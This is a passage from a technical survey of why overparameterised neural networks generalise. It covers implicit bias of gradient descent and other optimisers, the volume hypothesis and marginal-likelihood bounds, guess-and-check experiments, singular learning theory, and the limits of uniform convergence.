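In the one-point example, sign descent reached the fit whose largest weight is as small as possible. For squared loss, however, not every method minimises some norm of its own. Gunasekar and colleagues studied *steepest descent*, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length, as measured by a chosen norm. For one such norm and only two training examples, the final weights depended on the step size. Even with infinitesimal steps, the method did not reach the fit with the smallest value of that norm.

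### Classification and the largest margin

Classifiers are usually trained on the logistic loss or its multiclass version, cross-entropy. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, no finite weights bring this loss to zero. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so gradient descent makes the weight vector grow without limit. Only the vector's direction affects the predicted labels.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the one with the largest margin. After $t$ steps,

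$$w(t)=\hat w\,\ln t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the support vector machine's solution, the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets.

Training moves the weights towards the largest margin because an example with margin $m$ affects the weight updates roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$. An example with a margin of 10 therefore has about 22,000 times as much effect as one with a margin of 20. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the direction of the weights, and the weights line up with a positive combination of those examples, which is the condition that defines the largest margin.

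The starting weights do not affect the direction that gradient descent tends to in the limit. Suppose the only training point is $(3,4)$, with label +1, and the weights start at $(4,-3)$. Gradient descent adds a growing multiple of $(3,4)$ to them, so their direction tends to $(0.6,0.8)$, as it would from zero, but extremely slowly. For the added part to be ten times as long as the starting weights, the score on the training point must reach 250. The loss is then about $10^{-109}$, and reaching it takes more than $10^{107}$ steps. The score at the input $(4,-3)$ stays at 25 throughout, so the starting weights decide the label there at every finite time.

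In general, the distance from the largest-margin direction shrinks as $1/\ln t$, while the loss falls as $1/t$. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, which their theorem doesn't cover. Between passes 400 and 4,000 through the data, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003. The validation error fell from 9.1 to 8.9 per cent, but the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 because larger weights increase the loss on the remaining mistakes.

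Other optimisers can converge to other directions. For the exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss when margins are large, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent in any norm reaches the largest margin relative to that norm, from any starting point, if the steps are small enough. So the rule that fails for squared loss holds here, but it fails for AdaGrad, which divides each weight's step by the accumulated size of its past gradients. AdaGrad's final direction can depend on both the starting point and the step size. In a two-dimensional test by Soudry and colleagues, gradient descent converged to the usual largest-margin direction, but Adam had not reached it after two million passes.

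### Networks with several layers

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the margin result to many deep networks. A network is *homogeneous* if multiplying all its weights $\theta$ by any positive $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. The *normalised margin* is the smallest margin on the training set divided by $\|\theta\|^L$, which removes the effect of the weights' scale.

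Lyu and Li track a smoothed version. For the exponential loss, with total training loss $\mathcal L$, it is

$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\ln(1/\mathcal L)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network labels every training example correctly, $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases. The proof splits the motion of the weights into a change of length, $r=\|\theta\|$, and a change of direction, $\hat\theta=\theta/r$, and shows that

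$$\frac{d\ln\tilde\gamma}{dt}\;\ge\;L\,\Big\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\Big\|^2\Big/\frac{d\ln r}{dt}.$$

The length is always growing at this stage, so the right-hand side is never negative. Whenever the direction changes, the smoothed margin rises.

The final direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest normalised margin. These conditions guarantee the largest margin for a linear model but not for a deep network, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent ends with a smaller one. The theorem applies equally to true and random labels. It establishes that the margin rises, but not that it ends up large enough for a margin bound to be useful.

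Its assumptions exclude most networks in use. The proof does not cover networks with biases, and it covers ReLU networks only for *gradient flow*, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. In experiments on MNIST, convolutional networks with biases behaved similarly, but the normalised margin grew slowly. With a constant step size, it was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Making the steps longer as the loss fell raised it to about 0.0012, with a training loss below $10^{-800}$.

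### A case in which every norm grows

These results encouraged the hope that, for each architecture and optimiser, training minimises some norm. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a counterexample in *matrix completion*, the task of filling in a matrix's missing entries. Three entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are known and one is missing:

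$$W=\begin{pmatrix}?&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The model is a linear network, so $W$ is a product of two or more weight matrices, and training minimises the squared error on the known entries. In 2017 Suriya Gunasekar and others conjectured that, when the weights start small, gradient descent on such products finds the fit with the smallest *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values. These values measure how far the matrix stretches space along its main axes. Here the nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms are all smallest when the missing entry is 0.

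Razin and Cohen show that gradient flow can do the opposite. If the layers' weights start balanced, the determinant $w_{11}w_{22}-w_{12}w_{21}$ never changes sign during training. If it starts positive, $w_{11}w_{22}$ always exceeds $w_{12}w_{21}$. As the fit improves, $w_{12}w_{21}$ approaches 1 and $w_{22}$ approaches 0, so $w_{11}$ must grow without limit, and so must every norm of $W$. When each known entry is within 0.01 of its target, the missing entry $w_{11}$ is already above 98.

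Meanwhile the matrix becomes simpler in another sense, because one of its two singular values shrinks towards zero, although every exact fit has rank 2. Both singular values are 1 when the missing entry is 0, and they are about 100 and 0.01 when it is 100. The *effective rank*, which measures how evenly the total is spread across the singular values, falls from 2 to about 1.001.

Under common random initialisations, the determinant starts positive half the time. Razin and Cohen's proof that the training error reaches zero covers only two layers starting from a multiple of the identity matrix, though their experiments show the same behaviour in deeper products. The effect doesn't depend on the known entry being exactly 0. If it is 0.01, the missing entry need not go to infinity, but it still ends at 100 or more when the determinant starts positive.

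The example rules out a norm of the learned matrix as a general description of which solutions training reaches, though it doesn't refute the norm results for linear regression or separable data. Razin and Cohen propose low rank instead. They found a similar tendency towards low rank when factorising tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions), which corresponds to training a certain kind of non-linear network. In the original example, a bound that rises with the norm of $W$ would get worse throughout training even as the matrix came closer to rank 1.

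### The same network from a different start

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested how much the initial weights matter for standard image classifiers. They trained a network on copies of the training images with random labels until it had memorised them, then started ordinary training on the true labels from those weights. The table gives their results for ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99 per cent in every case.

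| Training on the true labels | Test accuracy from a random start (%) | Test accuracy from the memorising start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| With data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| With weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| With momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| With all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

In the first row, training from both starts uses the same architecture, training images, true labels and update rule, and reaches perfect training accuracy, but the generalisation gaps are 15 and 44 percentage points. A bound on the gap that covers every function this architecture can compute must therefore be at least 44 points on this dataset, even with correct labels.

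Plain stochastic gradient descent did little to undo the memorisation. It moved the weights by about 95 per cent of their final length from a random start, but by only 21 per cent from the memorising start. Liu and colleagues found similar damage across four architectures and four datasets, with test accuracy falling by up to 40 points.

They conclude that the optimiser's bias towards simple functions is too weak to overcome a bad start, and that explicit regularisation matters more than researchers had thought. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that networks generalise without explicit regularisation, since the plain method still reached 84.8 per cent from an ordinary start. But the momentum row complicates the conclusion, because momentum alone almost removed the difference between the two starts, even though it doesn't penalise complexity. At the usual setting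 of 0.9, momentum makes a sustained movement about ten times as fast, which may be enough to carry the weights away from the memorising solution.

When Liu and colleagues trained a 50-layer network in the same two ways, the network trained from the memorising start ended with larger norms, including the Frobenius norm. A norm-based measure would correctly rank this network as worse, but we could not tell from the measure alone that the start was the cause.

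### The same data with a different optimiser

Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad are *adaptive* methods, which divide each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients. A feature that appears in every example and one that appears only once can then gain weight at the same speed. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, gave a condition under which all three methods, starting from zero in a linear model with squared loss, end with weights of equal size that differ only in sign. The one-point example meets this condition, so Adam also ends at $(5/7,5/7)$. In Chatterjee and Zielinski's example, Adam gives the shared feature and each private feature a weight of 0.5, so its prediction for the fifth example is half the correct value instead of 80 per cent.

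Wilson and colleagues also built a dataset on which this equal weighting is disastrous. The label is +1 or −1, with +1 slightly more common. Each example has

- one feature equal to its label;
- two features that are always 1;
- private features equal to 1, one of them for a positive example and five for a negative one.

With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, gradient descent from zero gives the informative feature a weight of about 0.97 and each constant feature about 0.013, so it labels all new examples correctly. The adaptive methods give all three features a weight of 0.25. A new negative example then scores $-0.25+0.25+0.25=0.25$, which counts as positive. Adam therefore mislabels every new negative example, even though it fits the training set perfectly.

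Their evidence from real networks is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the best test error was 7.65 per cent with stochastic gradient descent and 9.60 per cent with RMSProp, the best of the adaptive methods. But the adaptive methods fitted the training data less well by the end, so this doesn't compare two perfect fits. The evidence is cleaner for a language model that parses sentences, where Adam had one of the best results on the training data and the worst on held-out data. In another parsing task, the two methods differed by only 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

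Adam nevertheless became a standard choice, and researchers now ask similar questions about Muon, a newer optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole. Muon orthogonalises the update, which makes all its non-zero singular values equal, so weak directions change the weights as much as strong ones. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that, with exact orthogonalisation and separable data, a linear model trained with Muon reaches the largest margin relative to the spectral norm. Gradient descent reaches the largest margin relative to the Frobenius norm, so the two methods can produce different classifiers from the same data.

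*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that stochastic gradient descent learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest, whereas Muon learns them all at an equal rate. Muon therefore reduces the error quickly but skips the simpler intermediate solutions. A two-layer transformer extrapolated to new but related data when trained with stochastic gradient descent, but not when trained with Muon. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) is more favourable to Muon, but compares it with Adam, so both findings could be correct.

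Optimisers can reach different solutions with similar generalisation gaps. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) compared Muon, stochastic gradient descent and Adam using a sharpness measure that adjusts for the scale of the weights. With a fixed step size, Muon's solutions had an average sharpness of 0.82, against 2.06 for stochastic gradient descent and 1.93 for Adam. When the step size followed a schedule, Muon's solutions were the sharpest. Yet the average gap stayed between 4 and 8 percentage points for every optimiser. Sharpness was correlated with the gap among networks trained by the same optimiser, but differences in sharpness between optimisers did not correspond to differences in the gap.

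### Explaining a small norm

A norm bound can show that a network with small weights and large margins has a limited generalisation gap, but explaining why the weights are small requires an analysis of training.

For linear regression, the full explanation exists. If some weight vector of length $M$ predicts every example in the population exactly, it also fits the training sample. Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest vector that fits the sample, so its solution has length at most $M$, however many weights the model has. For inputs of length at most $B$, the earlier bound of $MB/\sqrt n$ on Rademacher complexity then limits the generalisation gap for a bounded loss that changes gradually with the prediction. The limit on the norm follows from the training procedure and an assumption about the data, so it doesn't have to be measured after training. It also depends on starting from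 zero. In the one-point example, gradient descent from $(4,-3)$ ends with weights of length 5.1, although a vector of length 1 fits.

Few analyses do this for realistic networks. The theorems above cover linear models, homogeneous networks without biases, and products of matrices. Theorists have begun to relax these conditions, and *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) cites work on non-homogeneous deep networks. Some generalisation bounds use the training path directly. Experiments that sample weights at random test whether the bias requires gradient descent. But a typical network has biases and normalisation layers, and its developers train it with finite step sizes, often using Adam or Muon. They also stop after a limited number of passes, while the margin theorems describe a limit that even the one-point example would need more than $10^{107}$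 steps to approach.

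## Does the bias come from gradient descent or the architecture?

The implicit-bias theorems explain good generalisation by the path that training takes. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed a rival explanation, the *volume hypothesis*, in which the path hardly matters. According to this hypothesis, the weights that generalise well fill most of the space of weights that fit the training data, so nearly any way of finding a fit would end at one of them.

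To test the hypothesis, one can replace gradient descent with a search that has no bias of its own. *Guess-and-check* repeatedly draws all the weights at random from a fixed distribution, the prior, until the network fits every training example. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) note that this is equivalent to a single draw from the prior restricted to the weights that fit. "Volume" means probability under that restricted distribution. If guess-and-check generalises as well as gradient descent, the explanation must lie in the architecture and the data.

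### A bound from the probability of fitting

Let $P$ be the probability that a single random draw fits all $n$ training examples. Guess-and-check then needs about $1/P$ draws on average. Since each draw ignores the data, this is like listing about $1/P$ functions in advance and returning the first one that fits. Substituting $M \approx 1/P$ into the earlier bound for perfect fits in a class of $M$ functions, $(\ln M+\ln(1/\delta))/n$, suggests that population risk is at most about $\ln(1/P)/n$. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe this as an effective hypothesis class of size $1/P$.

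Valle-Pérez and Louis prove an exact version with a PAC-Bayes argument. Let $Q$ be the prior restricted to the functions that fit. On those functions, $Q$ is $1/P$ times the prior, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is exactly $\ln(1/P)$. Their theorem covers two-class problems in which some function in the class is always right. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, and at least $1-\gamma$ over the draw of $h$ from $Q$,

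$$-\ln(1-R(h))<\frac{\ln(1/P)+\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)+\ln(1/\gamma)}{n-1}.$$

This is the *marginal-likelihood bound*. In Bayesian statistics, $P$ is the marginal likelihood of the training labels.

Suppose that $P=2^{-1000}$ and $n=10{,}000$. Guess-and-check would take about $10^{301}$ draws, so nobody could run it. But $\ln(1/P)$ is only 693, and dividing by 10,000 gives about 7 per cent. With $\delta=\gamma=0.01$, the logarithmic terms add 18 to the numerator, and solving for $R(h)$ gives an upper bound of 6.9 per cent. The calculation doesn't use the number of weights.

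The random-label experiments don't undermine this bound, because $P$ depends on the labels. The probabilities of all $2^n$ labellings of the sample add up to 1, so their average is $2^{-n}$, and very few labellings can have a probability far above that. At $P=2^{-n}$, $\ln(1/P)/n$ equals $\ln 2$, which corresponds to an error rate of 50 per cent, the correct rate for random labels in two classes.

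### Why random networks favour simple functions

In the example, coin tosses would produce the right 10,000 labels with probability $2^{-10000}$. With random weights, $P$ can be as large as $2^{-1000}$ because many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. In 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis presented evidence that a function's probability under random weights falls roughly exponentially with the length of its description. This tendency is the *simplicity bias* of random networks. Chris Mingard, Louis and others later found that pushing random networks into a "chaotic" regime weakened the bias and made generalisation worse, which suggests that the bias contributes to generalisation.

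*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) shows how ReLU networks can give simple functions a large volume of parameter space. Suppose a network of width 10 computes the right function, and we place it inside a network of width 1,000. We give the other 990 units in each layer strongly negative biases and keep the weights from the small network into them close to zero. These units then always output zero, so the weights leading out of them can take any values. This construction constrains about 11,000 of the 1,001,000 weights and biases between two hidden layers and leaves the other 99 per cent free. A function that needed all 1,000 units would not leave these weights free.

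The volume of these near-copies gives a lower limit on $P$. If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ explains the data, a random fit by a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ has an error rate of order $wdWD/n$, up to logarithmic factors, where an error is a prediction that misses the true value by more than a small tolerance. The VC dimension of the larger network can be of order $W^2D^2$. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2024 for weights restricted to a finite set of values. With continuous weights, exact copies of the small network have zero volume, so Madhow and Wang had to show that slightly perturbed copies still fit.

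The bound still grows with $W$ and $D$. It therefore limits how much excess size can hurt generalisation, but doesn't explain why larger networks often generalise better. It also becomes weak when labels are noisy. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels are wrong, the guaranteed error rate is of order $W\epsilon$, which is useless at width 1,000 unless far fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

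Pakman and colleagues regard simplicity bias as more fundamental than the volume hypothesis. Whether a fit generalises depends on the true rule as well as the network. Fits that generalise can fill most of the space when the rule is simple and almost none of it when the rule is complicated.

### How well does the marginal-likelihood bound work?

Valle-Pérez and Louis approximated $P$ because they couldn't estimate it by counting successful draws. As a random network's layers become infinitely wide, the network approaches a Gaussian process, which means that its outputs on any set of images have a joint Gaussian distribution whose correlations depend on the architecture. Numerical methods can estimate the probability that this process gives every training image the right label.

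They tested the bound in more than 1,000 experiments, with 19 architectures and five image datasets whose classes they had merged into two. With 10,000 training images, the bound rose as they corrupted more labels, and it correctly ranked three datasets by difficulty. As the training set grew, the bound fell at roughly the same rate as test error. It also correctly ranked three ways of combining neighbouring signals in a convolutional network. Among modern architectures trained on 15,000 images, it correlated with test error, although the differences in error were small.

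The bound can be this close to the actual error because, when error rates are small, $\ln(1/P)/n$ is roughly the average of the error rates at all smaller sample sizes. Adding one training example multiplies $P$ by the probability that a random fit to the earlier examples labels the new one correctly, which is 1 minus the error rate at that sample size. $\ln(1/P)$ is therefore roughly the sum of those error rates, and dividing by $n$ gives their average. If the error rate falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, this average is about $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the current error rate, or twice it for $\alpha=1/2$.

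Zhang and Louis confirmed that for a ResNet-50 trained on 10,000 FashionMNIST images, the bound, unlike the path norm, rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, whatever the step size.

The bound also stays the same when it should change. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks from random and memorising starts, and the resulting networks had very different test accuracy. But $P$ depends only on the architecture, the prior and the labelled images, so any bound computed from it is the same for both networks. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows exceptions in a fraction $\gamma$ of the fitting volume, because training from the memorising start can end at one of those exceptions.

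The guarantee can carry over to gradient descent even if training doesn't sample fits exactly in proportion to their volume. Suppose that training is never more than $K$ times as likely as guess-and-check to return a function from any given set. Replacing $\gamma$ by $\gamma/K$ in the theorem then covers training too, and adds $\ln K/(n-1)$ to the bound. Even for $K=2^{100}$, this is only 0.7 percentage points with 10,000 examples. But no theorem establishes such a $K$ for training practical networks. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2021 that stochastic gradient descent returns functions with probabilities close to those of random sampling, but their comparison relied on the infinite-width approximation.

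That approximation also leaves out *feature learning*, the process by which a network's hidden layers adapt to the data during training. In the infinitely wide random network, the architecture fixes the features. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that on some datasets, feature learning can strongly affect how quickly error falls with more data. Valle-Pérez and Louis add that their calculation cannot reflect a network's width. They offer the bound to explain why large networks generalise at all, and leave it to other theories to explain the differences between training methods.

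### Random search against gradient descent

Chiang and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis directly. They found that networks produced by guess-and-check and by stochastic gradient descent had similar test accuracy at the same training loss, after adjusting for the scale of the weights. They concluded that the architecture was the main cause of generalisation and the optimiser's bias was secondary.

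Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the initial weights. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 using 16 images, and collected 2,000 networks from each method that classified every training image correctly. With every initial weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 study, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for gradient descent and 82.8 per cent for guess-and-check. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent. The accuracy of guess-and-check stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network doesn't change the labels the network predicts.

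The large initial weights had effectively stopped training early. They produce large scores, so once every label is right, the loss is tiny and the gradients are too small to move the decision boundary away from the training images. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks they had found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted the data perfectly, but further training improved almost all of them, so the fits that gradient descent reaches must be rare among all the fits in this setting.

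Wider networks generalised better when trained by gradient descent, but width made almost no difference with guess-and-check. It also didn't change the probability that random weights fit the data. Deeper networks usually generalised worse with guess-and-check, and either worse or the same with gradient descent. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they don't claim that depth is harmful with more data.

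Their evidence comes from very small samples, with at most 32 MNIST images or 24 CIFAR-10 images and only two classes. The samples are small because the number of guesses needed grows quickly with sample size. Coin tosses would match 16 binary labels about once in 65,000 attempts and 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion.

### When gradient descent is provably necessary

Alexander and colleagues avoid the computation that sampling requires by proving theorems about matrix factorisation, in which the learned matrix is a product of weight matrices. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. A solution generalises if it also predicts measurements it was not fitted to.

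Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check gets worse as the factors get wider. In the limit, a random matrix that fits the measurements is no more likely to generalise than one drawn without using them. This is because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so the measured part of the matrix gives no information about the unmeasured part. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small weights does recover the matrix in the two-layer linear case, under a standard condition on the measurements. Alexander and colleagues say their result is the first proof that guess-and-check can be worse than gradient descent.

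Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random Gaussian matrices is usually close to rank one. If the true matrix has rank one, random fits therefore tend to have the right structure, and the probability that guess-and-check generalises badly falls as $1/d$, where $d$ is the depth. The theorem applies to linear networks whose weights are rescaled so that the product has norm 1. If the true matrix had full rank, the same bias would presumably be a disadvantage.

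The experiments agreed with both theorems. With 15 measurements of a 5-by-5 matrix, guess-and-check's generalisation fell to chance level as width increased and improved as depth increased. Gradient descent generalised well at every width in the linear and tanh networks that the width theorem covers.

The width theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, and it holds the permitted training error fixed as the width grows. It also depends on the inputs having nothing in common, since each column of the matrix corresponds to the network's output for a different unit vector and these vectors are orthogonal. Photographs share structure, and a wide random network gives correlated outputs for similar images, so fitting the labels of some images carries information about others. The theorem is therefore compatible with the marginal-likelihood bound's success on image data, even though both use the infinite-width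 limit.

### Does more data reduce the difference?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion to Peleg and Hein in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*. They treated the weights as particles in a physical system and estimated how much of the weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the states that filled the most space generally performed better on test data than those found by stochastic gradient descent, and the advantage was larger in narrow networks. A related study, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, examines networks that fit their training data long before they generalise. It attributes the delay to gradient-based optimisers, whose bias would be a hindrance in such cases because they can trap these networks in fits that don't generalise.

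Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, since Yang and colleagues had used much larger training sets than Peleg and Hein. To test intermediate sizes, they needed an alternative to guessing. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics that estimates volumes with a random walk through the weights:

1. Propose flipping a few weights, each of which is either +1 or −1, and compute the new training and test accuracy.
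2. Compare the current volume estimates for the old and new accuracies. Always accept a move to a smaller estimated volume, and accept a move to a larger one with probability equal to the ratio of the two estimates.
3. Increase the estimate for whichever accuracies the walk is now at, which makes it less likely to return.
4. Once the walk visits all the accuracies about equally often, repeat with smaller increases until the estimates settle.

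The table shows test accuracy for the base network, which has 75,958 binary weights. "Random" is the test accuracy at which the volume of perfect fits is greatest, so guess-and-check would be most likely to end there. Gradient descent used the full training set at each step. The largest run took 645 hours.

| Training images | MNIST, random (%) | MNIST, gradient descent (%) | Fashion-MNIST, random (%) | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent (%) |
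|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Both tasks have ten classes, so guessing labels gives about 10 per cent accuracy. Random fits, which don't use gradient descent, do much better, reaching 75.0 per cent with 600 MNIST images. The architecture and the data are therefore enough to produce a good deal of generalisation.

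Gradient descent still adds 13.5 points at that size, down from 30.2 with 30 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that its advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows, although one deeper network on MNIST was an exception between 300 and 600 images. They also found that the volume of perfect fits became more concentrated around a narrow range of test accuracies.

The decline looks less clear when measured as a ratio of errors. On MNIST, random fits make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent when trained on 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when trained on 600. The difference in percentage points has to shrink eventually if both methods approach perfect accuracy, so a smaller difference doesn't by itself show that the optimiser matters less. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio does fall, from 1.7 to 1.4. It also falls on MNIST when random fits are compared with stochastic gradient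 descent, which did worse than the full-batch version in these tests.

The amount of data is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the disagreement, but these experiments don't settle it. They use at most a hundredth of the MNIST training set, and networks with binary weights may behave differently from ordinary ones. For example, increasing the width slightly improved random fits here, whereas Peleg and Hein found almost no effect.

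### Local volume and singular learning theory

Another version of the volume hypothesis concerns the region around one trained network instead of the whole set of fits. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe it as the idea that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of these regions are the main influence on which networks gradient descent produces. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) discusses tests with "poisoned" networks, which are trained on the usual data plus wrongly labelled examples. If these networks occupy much smaller regions, that could explain why ordinary training doesn't reach them. Fan, Sandlund and Ko grant that gradient descent also has other biases.

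Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* makes the idea of local volume precise. Near a best fit, the volume of weights with expected loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$ as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, where $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*. In a regular statistical model with $p$ parameters, every change to the best-fit parameters makes the fit worse, and $\lambda=p/2$. In a neural network, many changes to the weights leave the network's function unchanged, so $\lambda$ can be much smaller.

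Two loss functions, each with two weights, show the difference. For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. The loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its low-loss region contains both axes. The area of this region scales as $\epsilon^{1/2}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so $\lambda=1/2$. If both weights range from −1 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is one millionth, the second region is about 10,000 times as large as the first.

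The learning coefficient $\lambda$ replaces the parameter count. A sample of $n$ examples is barely enough to distinguish weights whose expected losses differ by less than about $1/n$. The weights that remain plausible have a prior probability of about $n^{-\lambda}$. Substituting this for $P$ in the earlier formula gives $\lambda\ln n/n$, compared with $(p/2)\ln n/n$ for a regular model.

These results describe Bayesian learning with large samples, in which a region's posterior probability depends on its prior volume and how well it fits the data. The starting weights, the step size and the order of the updates do not affect it. Researchers can also estimate a local version of $\lambda$ around a trained network, and this estimate might well differ between the two ResNet18 solutions that Liu and colleagues reached. But like any measure of the final weights, it would not predict which solution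 a new run will reach.

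## Can uniform convergence be rescued by restricting it to what training finds?

A natural way to repair uniform convergence is to restrict the class to the functions that training returns on typical samples from the real distribution, and then ask whether empirical and population risk are close for all of them. The random-label experiments showed that the class of everything training can reach on any labels is still too large. But training on correctly labelled photographs doesn't produce networks that have memorised noise, so the smaller class would exclude them.

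Nagarajan and Kolter took this repair as far as it can go. Choose a collection $\mathcal S_\delta$ of possible training samples with total probability at least $1-\delta$. Run the training procedure on each of them, and let $\mathcal H_\delta$ contain the functions it returns and nothing else. Their tightest algorithm-dependent bound is the smallest value that any choice of the collection gives to

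$$\sup_{S\in\mathcal S_\delta}\;\sup_{h\in\mathcal H_\delta}\big|R(h)-\hat R_S(h)\big|,$$

where $\hat R_S(h)$ is the empirical risk of $h$ on the sample $S$. Shrinking the class further would leave out functions that training does return, and the bound would then guarantee nothing about them. So if an argument uses norms or implicit bias only to narrow the class, its two-sided bound can't be smaller than this one. Nagarajan and Kolter's main theorem gives a learning problem in which training almost always returns an excellent classifier, yet this bound is close to 100 per cent.

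### The linear construction

Each input has a signal part $x_1$ and a noise part $x_2$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The signal is $x_1=2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$ in a few dimensions and $n$ is the number of training examples. The noise consists of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance $32/D$, and is unrelated to the label. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example, which gives

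$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The classifier is right about an input when the signed score $y\,(w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2)$ is positive. Take $n=1{,}000$ and $D=1{,}000{,}000$.

- On every input, the signal adds $2nu\cdot2u=4n\|u\|^2=4$ to the signed score.
- On a new input, the noise adds a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}\approx1.01$. The score is negative only if this amount is below $-4$, which happens about 4 times in 100,000.
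- On a training input, the input's own noise vector is one of the terms in $w_2$, so it adds its squared length, about 32. The other 999 terms add or subtract about 1. The score is therefore near 36.

If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and leave the signal and the label unchanged, the signal still adds 4 but the noise adds about $-32$, so the score is near $-28$. The classifier gets all 1,000 altered examples wrong, although its error rate on new data is 0.004 per cent.

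The general theorem holds for any $\varepsilon>0$ and $\delta<1/4$, provided $D$ is large enough (of order $n\ln(n/\delta)$ and $n\ln(1/\varepsilon)$). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the generalisation gap is at most $\varepsilon$, while the tightest algorithm-dependent bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$. The constants in the published proof would require about 11.6 million noise dimensions for 1,000 examples, but the direct calculation above shows that a million is enough.

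An ordinary norm bound does no better here. The weights have length about 190, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the margins are about 36, so the linear bound $MB/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ is 0.94 before constants. It stays at 0.94 for every sample size because the length of the weights grows as $\sqrt n$.

### Why the flipped sample has to stay

By Hoeffding's inequality, the flipped sample is atypical for this one classifier, so a bound with failure probability $\delta$ for that classifier alone may ignore it.

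But the flipped sample is exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric about zero. Training on the flipped sample would produce another excellent classifier, which would in turn misclassify every point in the original.

Uniform convergence allows only one set of ignored samples, shared by all the classifiers. Every sample $S$ has a flipped partner $S'$, and to avoid a large gap between population and empirical risk, we must ignore at least one sample from every pair, which amounts to at least half of all samples by probability. If the ignored samples can have a probability of at most $\delta = 0.01$, then at least 98 per cent of samples remain together with their partners. For almost all of these, the class contains the classifier trained on $S$, and the bound has to cover the difference between its population risk of 0.004 per cent and its empirical risk of 100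 per cent on $S'$.

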